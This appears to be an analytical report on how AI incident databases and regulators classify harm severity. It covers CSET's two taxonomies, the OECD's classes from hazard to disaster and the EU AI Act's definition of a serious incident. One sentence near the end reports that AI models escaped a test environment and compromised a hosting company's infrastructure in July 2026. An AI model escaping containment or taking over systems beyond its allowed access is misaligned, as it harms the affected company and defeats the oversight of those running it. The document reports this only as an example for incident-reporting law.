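Some of the boundaries would be hard for annotators to apply. For disruption on a national scale, "severe" and "critical" differ only in the words "significantly" and "seriously". No figure separates a "small number" of deaths from "many", and the financial criteria have no dollar amounts, although another field records an incident's total cost where reports give one. Injury first appears at "moderate", so two annotators who disagree about whether the Palo Alto boy's scrape was an injury could be two levels apart.

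Other harms have no clear place on the scale. Civil liberties appear in the definitions of minor, moderate and severe harm but not critical harm, so a worldwide violation of them could reach the top level only if annotators also counted it as a social or political disruption. Psychological harm appears at no level, although the annotators recorded it as caused or nearly caused in 18 of the 100 incidents, compared with 17 for physical harm. The severity definitions don't mention discrimination either, although the annotators recorded 23 incidents in which harm fell unevenly by race. They had to treat discrimination as a matter of civil liberties or social interests, or ignore it when choosing a level.

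### Near misses and actual harm

CSET defines the severity field as an estimate of "harm caused", yet four of the five levels include harm that nearly occurred. Herzberg's death meets the definition of severe, but the incident would also have met it if she had jumped out of the way at the last moment. NCC MERP's medication-error index, by contrast, puts a fatal error and one caught in time in different categories. The incident's page doesn't show how CSET's annotators rated Herzberg's death. It lists the 2021 taxonomy among those applied but displays only values from later taxonomies.

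There is a good case for CSET's approach. A faulty car is dangerous, and its engineers need to fix it, whether or not a pedestrian gets out of the way in time. Anyone counting victims, however, needs to know which incidents were near misses. CSET records this in a separate "Harm nearly missed?" field. According to CSET's published totals, 41 incidents caused harm, 15 were near misses and the remaining 44 were unclear.

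The annotators must often have rated severity without knowing whether harm had occurred. They marked severity itself as unclear or unknown in only 16 incidents, so at least 27 of the 44 have a severity level. The "or nearly" wording allows this, because an annotator who can't tell whether a machine injured someone or just missed can still choose "moderate". Many of the 27 may also be trivial events where it is debatable whether an inconvenience counts as harm.

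The totals for the two fields don't show how they overlap. Anywhere from none to all six of the incidents rated severe could be near misses. To find out, a researcher would have to download the complete database and compare the two fields for each incident.

### How CSET produced the ratings

According to the AI Incident Database's page on the taxonomy, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently. Their annotations then go through peer review, and a random selection goes through quality control before publication. On the same page, readers are warned that mistakes still happen and asked to report them.

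It is uncertain whether this procedure produced the severity ratings, because the description of it may have been written for CSET's later taxonomy. The page calls its taxonomy the "second edition", but CSET stated in 2023 that the 2021 taxonomy, with its 100 annotated incidents, was the first. The name at the top of the page, "CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID", is also the later taxonomy's name. The AI Incident Database has the same paragraph about two annotators on a page for the later taxonomy, and its *CSETv1 Charts* page also calls the later taxonomy the second edition.

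The simplest explanation is that someone reused the later taxonomy's introduction on the earlier taxonomy's page. The description of double annotation may have come with it. McGregor says in the launch post that students filled in the fields, but not how many worked on each incident.

Even if two people did rate every incident, the AIID's page on the taxonomy has no figure for how often they agreed. An agreement rate for the severity field would have shown whether annotators could tell "significantly" from "seriously". McGregor had anticipated the need for consistent ratings in the founding paper, where he imagined a civil society group adding a fairness taxonomy, with documentation and software tools to help raters reach the same answers.

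### What the counts show

The AIID's page lists only the five most common values in each field. In the severity field, those five account for 99 of the 100 incidents.

| Severity | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 46 |
| Minor | 19 |
| Moderate | 12 |
| Severe | 6 |
| Unclear or unknown | 16 |
| Not listed | 1 |

"Critical" is the only level missing from the list, so at most one incident received that rating. The obvious candidate is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and which the AIID treats as one incident.

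More than half of the incidents with a known severity level are negligible, so the median level is negligible. Six or seven of the 100 incidents are severe or critical. If all 16 unclear incidents also belonged in those two levels, the total would be 22 or 23, so their share of this small collection could be anywhere from 6% to 23%.

The counts are an even worse guide to AI failures in general. At the launch, McGregor warned that people at the Partnership on AI's partner organisations had reported much of the original data. He considered this a major reason companies such as Google and Facebook appeared so often. Google developed the systems in 18 of CSET's 100 incidents.

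The counts are also inconsistent. Another field records whether anyone died, and annotators marked it "true" for eight incidents. A single death is enough for a severe rating, so all eight should be severe or critical. But only six incidents are rated severe and at most one is rated critical, so at least one incident with a death must have a lower level, an "unclear" rating or no rating. If the unlisted incident isn't critical, at least two must.

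The mistake may be in the severity field or in the field for deaths. Or an annotator may have known about a death but rated only the harm that seemed attributable to the AI system. We can't tell from the totals, because they don't identify the incident. One wrong record out of 100 matters more here than in most datasets because so few incidents are in the upper levels. Moving one fatal incident up to "severe" would raise the total of severe and critical incidents from seven to eight, or by about 14%. Researchers looking for fatal incidents should use the field for deaths rather than the severity level.

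### Where the scale came from

The scale's origin matters beyond CSET because the OECD later reprinted the scale. Neither CSET's field definitions nor McGregor's launch post cites a source for it. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a CSET policy brief that used the taxonomy as a basis, doesn't present the severity scale.

Arnold and Toner do credit sources for other ideas. Their brief sorts AI failures into three types: failures of robustness, when unusual inputs cause a malfunction; failures of specification, when a system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted; and failures of assurance, when people cannot adequately monitor or control it. They thank DeepMind's safety team for this framework. CSET's taxonomy has a field with the same three categories, so that field's origin is documented. The brief also recommends the NTSB's aviation database as a model,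 but only for sharing information about accidents and near misses. As in McGregor's paper, CSET took only the idea of a common record from aviation.

CSET may not have invented the severity scale. It credited others in a brief, but the brief doesn't include the scale, so CSET had no reason to cite a source for it there. The taxonomy's page also uses outside wording without a citation in at least one other field. Its names for economic sectors, such as "Public administration and defence" and "Arts, entertainment and recreation", closely match headings in the United Nations' standard classification of industries. The British spelling of "defence" is hard to explain otherwise, since CSET is at a university in Washington.

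Someone could have carried a severity scale over from aviation or engineering in the same way. McGregor helped build CSET's taxonomy only months after he described the severity entry in the NTSB's database. But CSET's levels don't match those in the military standard MIL-STD-882, where "critical" is the second-highest category and covers harm well short of mass deaths. Both scales use the words "negligible" and "critical", but no source is named, so the overlap doesn't establish that CSET borrowed from the standard.

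## 2022–2024: CSET's second taxonomy drops the severity rating

CSET applied its five-level severity scale to 100 incidents and then abandoned it. From June 2022 a CSET team annotated AIID incidents with new fields that show whether an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it or could cause it later. For physical harm, annotators also count the people killed and injured, but no field rates how bad the harm was.

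In July 2023, Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase explained the thinking behind the new fields in the CSET AI Harm Framework, a set of definitions that any organisation can adapt to its own data. CSET adapted the framework for the AIID to make its second taxonomy, CSETv1. The framework leaves some choices open, such as whether a scraped knee counts as physical harm, so CSET had to settle them before its annotators could start work.

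### The four elements of an AI harm

CSET counts something as an AI harm only if it has all four of these elements:

1. an entity that experienced
2. a harm event or harm issue, with
3. a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place or the natural environment. An "event" is harm that definitely occurred, and an "issue" is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have.

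A harm is directly linked to an AI system if it would not have occurred had the system been absent or behaved differently. The system need not be the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI did not contribute to the crash, so CSET does not count it as an AI harm. It does count Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona, because the Uber car's software did not reliably classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her too late. The system doesn't have to malfunction. Deepfake pornography is an AI harm even when the image generator does exactly what its user wants.

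The framework doesn't define AI. For CSETv1, CSET included machine learning and other contemporary techniques but excluded statistical formulas, rule-based algorithms and traditional automation. This rules out some serious harms. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that underestimated the risk to African-American patients, probably affecting the care of tens of thousands of people. CSET doesn't treat this as an AI harm because the formula isn't AI.

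The four elements of CSET's definition of AI harm exclude a substantial share of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database charts CSET's annotated incidents by sector, both in total and counting only those that meet the definition. In law enforcement, 14 of 16 incidents meet it, as do 21 of 28 in transport and storage, but only 6 of 15 in education.

### Tangible and intangible harm

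Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. CSET's examples include a broken arm, a damaged car and a loss of income. People usually can't observe intangible harm directly, although it may have visible effects. If a child watches a violent YouTube video and cries, an onlooker can see the video and the tears but not the harm itself, and the video might also harm a child who doesn't cry.

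A single incident can involve both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Many of them fell into debt, which is a tangible harm. The model treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families, which is an intangible harm.

In CSETv1, tangible harm means physical injury or death, financial loss, or damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. For intangible harm, annotators look for only three types, which CSET calls "special interest" harms:

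- detrimental content, such as misinformation and hate speech
- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race or disability
- violations of human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms

CSET chose these because they were fairly common in the AIID, mattered to policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. It left privacy violations and psychological harm for possible later editions, although the first taxonomy had a place to record psychological harm.

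CSET also requires a tangible harm to affect a specific entity that someone could in principle identify, such as a misdiagnosed patient, whereas for an intangible harm, a description of the affected group is enough. One of CSET's examples is a study that found Google's advertising system showed ads for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names associated with Black people. This counts as an intangible harm without the researchers having to identify anyone who lost a job offer as a result.

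### A red light and three outcomes

CSET explains its levels of tangible harm with the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle.

| What happens when the car runs the red light | Level |
|---|---|
| The car hits and injures a pedestrian | Harm event |
| A pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second | Near miss, or "imminent" potential for harm |
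| Nobody is at or near the intersection | Issue, or "non-imminent" potential for harm |

The software makes the same mistake each time, and the level depends only on who was nearby and how quickly they moved. The case with the empty intersection still counts as an issue because the car could plausibly hit someone next time. Developers can also find issues before anyone is in danger. CSET's example is that self-driving cars' sensors tend to work poorly in snow.

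An event is a near miss if harm would have occurred if not for "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention". A pedestrian leaping out of the way clearly qualifies, but a safety driver braking in time may not, because intervening is the safety driver's job. CSETv1 gives near misses their own level, while the general framework treats them as a type of issue, much as the OECD treats them as a type of hazard.

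The 2021 severity levels did not distinguish harm that occurred from harm that nearly occurred, so researchers had to check another field to tell which had happened. The levels in CSETv1 make this distinction.

CSET doesn't make the same distinction between actual and potential harm when the harm is intangible. After reviewing many incidents, it decided that the line was too unclear and that reports in the AIID often had too little detail to draw it. One field therefore covers both special interest harms and the risk of them. The AIID's field definitions set a stricter rule for discrimination, which annotators should record only if there is clear evidence that it occurred.

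The origins of these categories are mostly undocumented. CSET discussed AI harm with several outside organisations, including the OECD, the US standards agency NIST and the AIID's operator, and aligned its terms with theirs "when possible", but it doesn't specify which terms. "Issue" was also the AIID's word for harm that had yet to occur, so CSET may have taken it from there. For its list of intangible harms, CSET cites a legal article about the intangible risks of modern products. Its near-miss rule resembles near misses in aviation, engineering and medicine, but CSET names no source from those fields for it.

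### What the "tangible harm level" measures

CSETv1's "AI tangible harm level" field records how close the harm came to happening, though a reader could easily mistake it for a severity rating. The field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* show how an annotator chooses the level.

The annotator starts with eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects, whether anyone had deployed it and whether the incident was only a test. The answers help the annotator judge whether to expect harm. The annotator decides whether tangible harm occurred, was imminent or was possible but not imminent, before considering whether AI was involved. The annotator then checks for an AI system, a clear link between the technology and the outcome, and an identifiable victim. The harm level depends on all these answers. The Delhi train crash would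 pass the check for tangible harm but fail the check for a clear link to the technology, so it wouldn't count as an AI harm event.

Any injury, even scraped skin, counts as a harm event. This rule settles whether the Palo Alto boy's scrape was an injury, but it does not account for how serious an injury is, so a scraped knee is a harm event while a bus full of passengers narrowly avoiding going off a bridge is a near miss.

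Annotators record two quantities that give some idea of severity, the number of people who died and the number injured. The injury count excludes deaths and gives every injury the same weight. If one person loses a limb and another scrapes an elbow, the count is two. A separate field shows whether any of the quantities are estimates.

The framework suggests that users might also record the size of a financial loss, but the AI Incident Database lists no field for it in CSETv1. Financial loss still counts as tangible harm, so a $50 scam and a $50 million trading loss would both be harm events. Unless an annotator mentioned the amounts in the notes, a researcher would have to read the news reports to tell the two losses apart.

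### Why CSET left severity out

CSET doesn't explain why it dropped the 2021 scale. Hoffmann and Frase presented severity and "spread" (how many people or places a harm affects) as things to add to the framework later. They wrote that research into ways of measuring both was continuing, "in particular for intangible harm".

The annotators' experience suggests why intangible harm was the obstacle. They agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In October 2020, for example, a Scottish football club broadcast a match with an AI-controlled camera that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might argue that it harmed the referee or the fans by distressing them. Annotators who disagree about whether there was any harm can hardly agree on how severe it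 was.

Separating severity from spread would also have addressed a weakness of the 2021 scale, which mixed the two. An incident could move from "severe" to "critical" because more people died or because disruption spread from a region to the whole world, even if the harm to each person stayed the same. Separate ratings would have let researchers distinguish an incident that ruins one person's life from one that slightly inconveniences every user of a social network.

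These reasons are weaker for tangible harm. CSET could have kept a severity scale for injuries and financial losses, like the one in the US military's MIL-STD-882E, and left intangible harm unrated. A partial scale might have led users to pay less attention to discrimination and rights violations, but CSET doesn't discuss the option.

### Whether the annotators agreed

Reducing disagreement was one of CSETv1's main purposes, according to Paeth and colleagues. They say answers became more consistent partly because the questions about the setting focused annotators on essential details. They don't give an agreement rate, and neither does the 2023 framework.

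The data for calculating a kappa should exist, since two annotators classified each incident independently. The AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual annotators, including "Annotator-1" and "Annotator-3", but these pages contain only the field definitions, not the annotators' answers. Anyone with both sets of answers could calculate one kappa for the harm level and another for the intangible harms, which would show whether the harm level was really easier to judge.

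A high kappa for the harm level wouldn't prove that the levels were correct. To judge whether there was a direct link, CSET's annotators must decide what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently, which Paeth and colleagues point out may be impossible to establish. News reports also often omit technical details, so annotators may struggle to tell whether a system was AI. They can answer "maybe" to both questions, and two annotators who do so count as agreeing even though they have learned little about the incident.

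### The end of the annotation work

CSET annotated "nearly 300" incidents with this taxonomy from June 2022 to June 2024, according to a third-party copy of the introduction to CSET's (2023) online repository for its annotation guide. The introduction also says that CSET has discontinued the work but that the team will still answer questions.

Other counts are lower. In September 2024, Paeth and colleagues found 214 AIID incidents with classifications from this taxonomy. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) put the number at "more than 200". None of these sources explains the gap. CSET may have annotated several dozen incidents without publishing the results, perhaps because they were early trials or hadn't been peer reviewed. For anyone using the data, 214 is the safer figure.

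Those 214 incidents were less than 30% of the AIID at the time, and they aren't a representative sample because, as Hoffmann acknowledges, CSET did not choose them at random. The share of them that involved a death, for example, may differ from the share in the whole database.

CSET appears never to have published the promised extension for severity and spread. In August 2026, it was still promising on the framework's web page to cover both in "future versions". In her 2025 follow-up, Hoffmann identifies six mechanisms by which harm occurs, including misuse, attacks on AI systems and failures of human oversight. She checked them against a new random sample of 200 incidents and found that AI failures, such as errors and biased output, contributed to 89. The mechanisms don't indicate severity, since an AI failure could mean a fatal car crash or a search engine that ranks men's profiles above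 women's.

### What researchers gained and lost

The table compares the information about harm in CSET's two taxonomies.

| Information | First taxonomy (2021) | Second taxonomy (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | Five levels | None |
| Whether harm occurred | Harm caused, near miss or unclear | Event, near miss or issue, for tangible harm only |
| Deaths | Whether anyone died | Number of deaths |
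| Injuries | Part of the severity criteria | Number of injuries |
| Financial loss | Total cost, if known | No field for the amount |
| Psychological harm | Recorded | No separate field |

The second taxonomy is clearly better for recording deaths. A count gives more information than a severity level, and researchers can add counts together, which they can't do with ordinal levels. They also don't have to decide how many deaths count as "many". Dropping the severity rating also prevents contradictions between it and the number of deaths, which occurred at least once in the 2021 data.

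Injury counts are less useful, because sorting by them would put an accident that bruises 12 people above one that paralyses a single person. An extra field for the worst injury, with a few levels like those in ISO 26262, would have fixed this without requiring annotators to compare injuries with discrimination.

Both counts also depend on what the AIID's editors treat as one incident. Paeth and colleagues note that some reports group many similar accidents without enough detail to separate them. One AIID record, for instance, covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A researcher looking for the deadliest accident could mistake a record like that for a single accident.

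Dropping the severity rating loses the most information about intangible harm, for which CSETv1 has neither levels nor counts of victims. The Dutch benefits scandal and the Google ads both involve differential treatment, and CSETv1's field for it records only whether it occurred. The Dutch families' debts count as tangible harm, but the annotations don't give an amount. MIT later based ten of its tracker's harm categories on CSET's taxonomy and added severity levels to them. Anyone using CSET's own annotations to find the worst cases of discrimination has to read the reports.

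## 2022–2024: the OECD's survey of standards and its classes from hazard to disaster

While CSET was removing severity from its annotations, the OECD was developing classes of AI event that would partly indicate severity. OECD staff collected definitions from more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks, and later named sources for most of the classes they proposed. The origins of these classes are better documented than those of any other severity scheme in AI incident databases. The named sources are mainly a draft EU law and two disaster-relief organisations. The survey quotes several engineering standards, but the OECD did not trace any of its classes to a particular one.

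### What the OECD collected

An OECD expert group began work on AI risks and incidents in 2020, and in mid-2022 it held workshops on what should count as an AI incident. The OECD set up a separate group on incidents in January 2023. Irina Orssich of the European Commission and Elham Tabassi of the US standards agency NIST were two of its four co-chairs. Sean McGregor, founder of the AIID, and Heather Frase, co-author of CSET's framework, gave feedback. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) presented the survey's results in October 2023. The follow-up paper, *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), gives the number of frameworks surveyed as over 30, which is consistent with the survey's reference list.

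Much of the survey consists of quoted definitions. The table shows the main ones from engineering, aviation, nuclear power and medical devices.

| Source | What the OECD quoted it for |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, on electronic safety systems | "Harm": death, injury, or damage to health, property or the environment |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51, on writing safety standards | "Harm", "hazard", "hazardous event" and "hazardous situation" |
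| ISO 26262, on road vehicles | "Harm" as physical injury or damage to health, and "hazard" as a source of harm caused by a malfunction |
| US and EU aviation rules | "Incident" and "accident", plus the EU's "serious incident" |
| INES, the nuclear event scale | "Incident" for events up to level 3, "accident" from level 4 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | "Incident" and "serious incident" |

Most of these quotations define a term but don't grade severity. ISO 26262 has four classes of injury, for example, but the OECD quoted only its definitions. The survey's references omit several of the most detailed older scales, including the US military's MIL-STD-882, the ten-point scores of failure mode and effects analysis, the medication-error index and the grades used in cancer trials. The survey therefore provides no evidence of borrowing from any of them.

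The quoted sources also use the same words for different things. In aviation and nuclear power, an "incident" is less serious than an "accident". The OECD considered the word "accident" but didn't make it a class. Perset and colleagues point out that the word could mislead when somebody intends the harm, as in a cyberattack or a malicious deepfake. The OECD used "incident" for events that cause harm, so it would class many of aviation's incidents as hazards.

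The quoted definitions of "serious incident" also conflict. Perset and colleagues introduce serious incidents as events commonly associated with significant harm, but the first definition they quote, from aviation, includes near misses. Under the OECD's 2024 definitions, a near miss between two airliners caused by an AI system would be a serious hazard rather than a serious incident.

The survey also reprints CSET's five-level severity scale from 2021 as an example of efforts to classify AI harms, though the OECD didn't adopt any of the five levels. Perset and colleagues describe CSET's taxonomy as a step towards a general classification system, which they thought did not yet exist. By then CSET's annotators had been using the second taxonomy, without the scale, for more than a year. The survey doesn't mention the change, possibly because the OECD consulted the AIID's page on the older taxonomy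 in March 2023, before CSET published its new framework.

### Severity categories that need confirming

One table in the survey matches seven types of harm with standards or laws and the categories they supposedly use.

| Type of harm | Source | Categories, according to the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | IEC 60950-1 | Slight, moderate and severe injury |
| Environmental | ISO 14001 | Minor and major impact |
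| Economic | Basel Framework for banks | Based on the size of the loss |
| Reputational | ISO 26000 | Based on the potential effect on reputation or trust |
| Public interest | ISA/IEC 62443 | Levels of security, reliability and integrity |
| Fundamental rights | IEEE 7000-2021 and the proposed EU AI Act | Not applicable |
| Psychological | EU General Product Safety Regulation | Not applicable |

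The survey's entry for physical harm attributes three injury categories to IEC 60950-1, a safety standard for information technology equipment, but cites IEC 61508, a different standard. It gives no reference for IEC 60950-1. Readers can't tell from the survey whether the categories come from either standard. Perset and Aranda repeated the claim in May 2024 with the same reference.

The OECD's claims about the two ISO standards, ISO 14001 on environmental management systems and ISO 26000 on social responsibility, are also unconfirmed. The OECD cites each standard as a whole and gives no clause or page for the categories. For ISO 26000, the survey's text lists "minor", "moderate" and "major" effects on reputation, but its table gives no levels. Anyone who wants to cite these categories would need to check the standards first.

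The table would offer little to borrow even if every entry were correct. The levels in ISA/IEC 62443 describe how well an industrial control system is protected, not how much harm its failure would do. The OECD lists no categories for fundamental rights or psychological harm, an area where CSET also had trouble when it tried to measure intangible harm. The doubtful entries did not affect the OECD's own classes, because none of them uses the category names in the table.

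### Why near misses became hazards

The expert group's first classification had four levels, from least to most severe: hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. Perset and colleagues illustrate the lower levels with self-driving cars. Cars on sale with a known defect are a hazard. If one fails to stop at an intersection but does no identified harm, that is a near miss, and if it does harm, that is an incident. An incident involving bodily injury or death could be classed as severe.

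People at the workshops wanted to record events in which an AI system nearly caused harm, so that others could learn from them. They defined a near miss as an event in which circumstances, rather than a safety measure, prevented the harm. But the experts eventually agreed to count near misses as hazards, because they thought it too difficult to determine objectively when a hazard had come close to causing an incident.

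Although CSET and the OECD had consulted each other, they set different thresholds for a near miss. CSET counts a self-driving car running a red light as a near miss only if it nearly hits someone. In the OECD's example, the car only has to fail to stop and cause no identified harm. Aviation investigators also have to judge whether an accident was highly probable, but they can examine the aircraft and question the crew. Someone who classifies AI events from news articles often can't tell whether a pedestrian was one metre from the car or twenty.

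Merging the classes avoided that judgment but made "hazard" very broad. Perset and colleagues suggest that poor-quality training data may be a hazard, because it could produce a biased system that harms people later. A near miss in which a car passes a few centimetres from a child is now in the same class. Anyone who wants to study near misses has to pick them out of the hazards by reading the records.

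Another weakness of the original order was that it ranked every near miss below every incident, so a narrowly avoided train crash would have ranked below a dented bumper. By October 2023 the experts were considering four classes: hazard, serious hazard, incident and serious incident. The avoided train crash could then be a serious hazard, but the OECD still had no rule for whether a serious hazard is worse than an ordinary incident.

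The meaning of "serious hazard" changed between the two papers. In 2023, Perset and colleagues suggested using the term when there was a *high probability* that a hazard might lead, or might have led, to a serious incident. In 2024, Perset and Aranda required only that the event could *plausibly* lead to one. The later test is much easier to meet. Almost any fault in a self-driving car's braking software could plausibly kill someone, even if the chance is tiny, so most such faults would be serious hazards. A count of serious hazards would then be a poor measure of how many events came close to disaster.

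### The five classes and their sources

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024. It writes in *Name it to tame it* that it had deliberated for more than 18 months. It added a new class, the AI disaster, to the previous four.

| Class | Definition in brief | Sources that Perset and Aranda name |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident | A 2022 OECD concept note, the draft EU AI Act and expert discussions |
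| Serious AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster | None |
| AI incident | Leads directly or indirectly to harm | The same as for AI hazard |
| Serious AI incident | Leads directly or indirectly to death or another serious harm | The draft EU AI Act |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may strain or overwhelm its own resources | The UN's disaster-risk office and the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation |

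An AI incident has to involve at least one of four kinds of harm:

- harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

These categories cover more than their names suggest. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health. They put financial loss and damage to a company's reputation under property, and hate speech, misinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights. Harm can also occur before anyone uses a system, for instance if a developer breaches copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

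The classes for actual harm are nested, so every AI disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. A database with 100 incidents, of which ten are serious and one of those is a disaster, contains 100 events, not 111. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one, but the OECD does not specify how many.

The OECD's definition of an ordinary incident is partly a weakened version of the EU's definition of a *serious* one. The 2022 concept note covered harm to people, property and the environment and infringements of human rights, but not disruption of infrastructure. The draft AI Act had a clause on "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD's definition of an incident has nearly the same clause without those adjectives, and its definition of a serious incident includes them. Perset and Aranda name the draft Act as a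 source for both definitions, so the borrowing is documented.

The origin of the word "hazard" is less certain. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, a hazard is a potential *source* of harm, such as a defective brake. The OECD's hazard is an event, a circumstance or a series of events, which is closer to what the guide calls a hazardous event or situation. Perset and Aranda credit the survey as a basis for the classification as a whole, so engineering usage probably had some influence. But they don't name the guide, or any other engineering standard, as a source for this definition, so the shared word establishes only a resemblance.

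The "disaster" class comes from a single wording that the survey attributes to both the UN office and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, so their contributions can't be separated. The class depends on how well the victims can cope. If an AI system caused a week-long power cut, it might be a disaster on an island with a single power plant but not in a city that could draw electricity from elsewhere. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people but arguably didn't overwhelm any community's ability to function. Under the OECD's scheme, they might be no higher than a serious incident, the same class as an event that kills one person.

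The OECD wanted to give regulators in different countries a common vocabulary, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The paper's own working definition counts near misses as incidents.

### The AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation

The OECD took much of its definition of "serious incident" from the EU's draft AI Act, whose definition closely resembled the one in the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation. The table compares the definitions in the regulation, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, and the final 2024 text.

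| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, 2021 proposal | AI Act, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that might have happened or might still happen | Included | Included | Not included |
| Harm to people | Death or serious deterioration in health | Death or serious damage to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Public health | Serious threat | Not listed | Not listed |
| Critical infrastructure | Not listed | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
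| Property and environment | Not listed | Serious damage | Serious harm |
| Fundamental rights | Not listed | Covered outside the main definition | Breach of EU-law obligations that protect them |

The proposal and the regulation have almost the same opening. Both cover an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads, or "might have led or might lead", to one of the listed harms. The final Act also has the same reporting deadlines as the adopted regulation: 15 days in general, ten after a death and two in the most urgent cases. Under the Act, the two-day deadline applies to disruptions of critical infrastructure and "widespread infringements", meaning breaches of EU law that affect people in several member states.

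The two definitions are so similar that coincidence is unlikely, but official documents on the definition don't confirm the borrowing. Perset and colleagues print both in the same table without suggesting that one came from the other. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the reporting duty in detail and compares the Act's wording with the device regulation's, but it doesn't name the regulation as the model. If the Commission ever acknowledged a model, it most likely did so in the explanatory memorandum or impact assessment that accompanied its 2021 proposal.

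The Commission's guidance lists what "serious harm to a person's health" can include, such as a life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital or surgery to prevent permanent damage. According to a footnote, official guidance on medical devices inspired the list. The borrowing is therefore documented for the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but not for the definition itself.

The final Act differs most from the device regulation in its treatment of near misses. EU lawmakers dropped the words "might have led or might lead" from the 2021 proposal, so an event has to cause one of the listed harms to be a serious incident. If an AI system that controls traffic signals nearly caused a fatal collision, that would be a serious incident under the proposal but not under the final Act. AI systems that are themselves medical devices still follow the device rules for harm to health, so a near miss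 by a diagnostic system can be reportable. The OECD kept both actual and potential harm, classing the first as a "serious incident" and the second as a "serious hazard".

The Act's definition sets a single threshold. An event counts as serious if it causes any of the listed harms, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* infers from the word "any" that the Act doesn't rank them. A regulator who receives one report of a death and another of a discriminatory hiring system can't tell from the class which is worse under the law.

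The final text applies the word "serious" to every harm except death and breaches of fundamental rights. Under a literal reading, one unlawful rejection by a hiring system could therefore be a serious incident. The European Commission avoids this by interpreting the rights clause narrowly, so companies need to report only breaches that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. The OECD solved the same problem by adding "serious" to its own definition.

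The European Commission in turn quotes the OECD's definitions in its guidance and aims to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting rules. But the National Law Review reported that an amending law in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

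The Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the scope of that duty is disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this event was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

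### Vague words or arbitrary numbers

Neither the OECD nor the EU has a fully satisfactory way to decide when harm becomes serious. Perset and colleagues explain that severity levels without numbers risk being vague and subjective, but numerical thresholds may be arbitrary. A threshold that makes sense in one country may also make little sense in another.

If the OECD had set the threshold for a serious financial loss at $25,000, that would equal six months' income in a country where a typical household earns $50,000 a year, but ten years' income where it earns $2,500. In the poorer country, a loss could ruin a family long before it counted as serious. The OECD could instead set the threshold at six months' income, which would be $1,250 in the poorer country. But then a $2,000 loss would be serious there and not in the richer country, so the number of serious incidents would no longer show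 where people lost the most money.

Deaths are easier to compare because they don't need adjusting for prices or incomes. The OECD and the EU both count an incident as serious if even one person dies. Annotators can apply this threshold consistently if they know that someone died and that the AI system contributed. But it doesn't distinguish one death from a hundred, and most AI incidents don't kill anyone.

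The European Commission's draft guidance uses a percentage for damage to property. It treats damage as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and adds that the cost should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A percentage works in any currency, which answers one of the OECD's objections, but the choice of 5% is still arbitrary and the Commission doesn't explain it. It also produces odd results. Wrecking a €400 bicycle could count as serious damage, but €90,000 of damage to a €2 million machine would not, because the minimum for the machine is €100,000. The Commission lists other considerations, such as the effect on people's livelihoods, but doesn't explain how to weigh them against the price.

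For harm to health, the Commission relies mostly on outcomes that people can check, such as admission to hospital. Aviation law similarly defines a serious injury partly by the length of a hospital stay. This makes the judgment less subjective without putting a price on an injury. But the Commission's list also includes *temporary* impairment of a body function, which, read literally, could cover a sprained wrist. Hospital admission isn't a completely consistent test either, because hospitals in different countries admit patients for different reasons.

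Breaches of fundamental rights are even harder to assess because the Commission requires them to be on a "large scale" without giving a number of victims. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says many terms in the Act's definition are undefined or vague, and reports broad industry criticism of this. A company with a discriminatory credit-scoring system would have to decide within 15 days whether to report it, without knowing whether 50 rejected applicants are enough.

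Participants in the OECD's workshops thought it might be impractical to get broad agreement on a short definition of harm. They suggested having those affected and those responsible assess each case instead. That could produce better judgments about unusual harms, but it would be slow and poorly suited to a database that classifies thousands of news stories. The participants also expected severity to determine what companies have to report. A single threshold may be enough for that, but researchers comparing incidents need finer levels.

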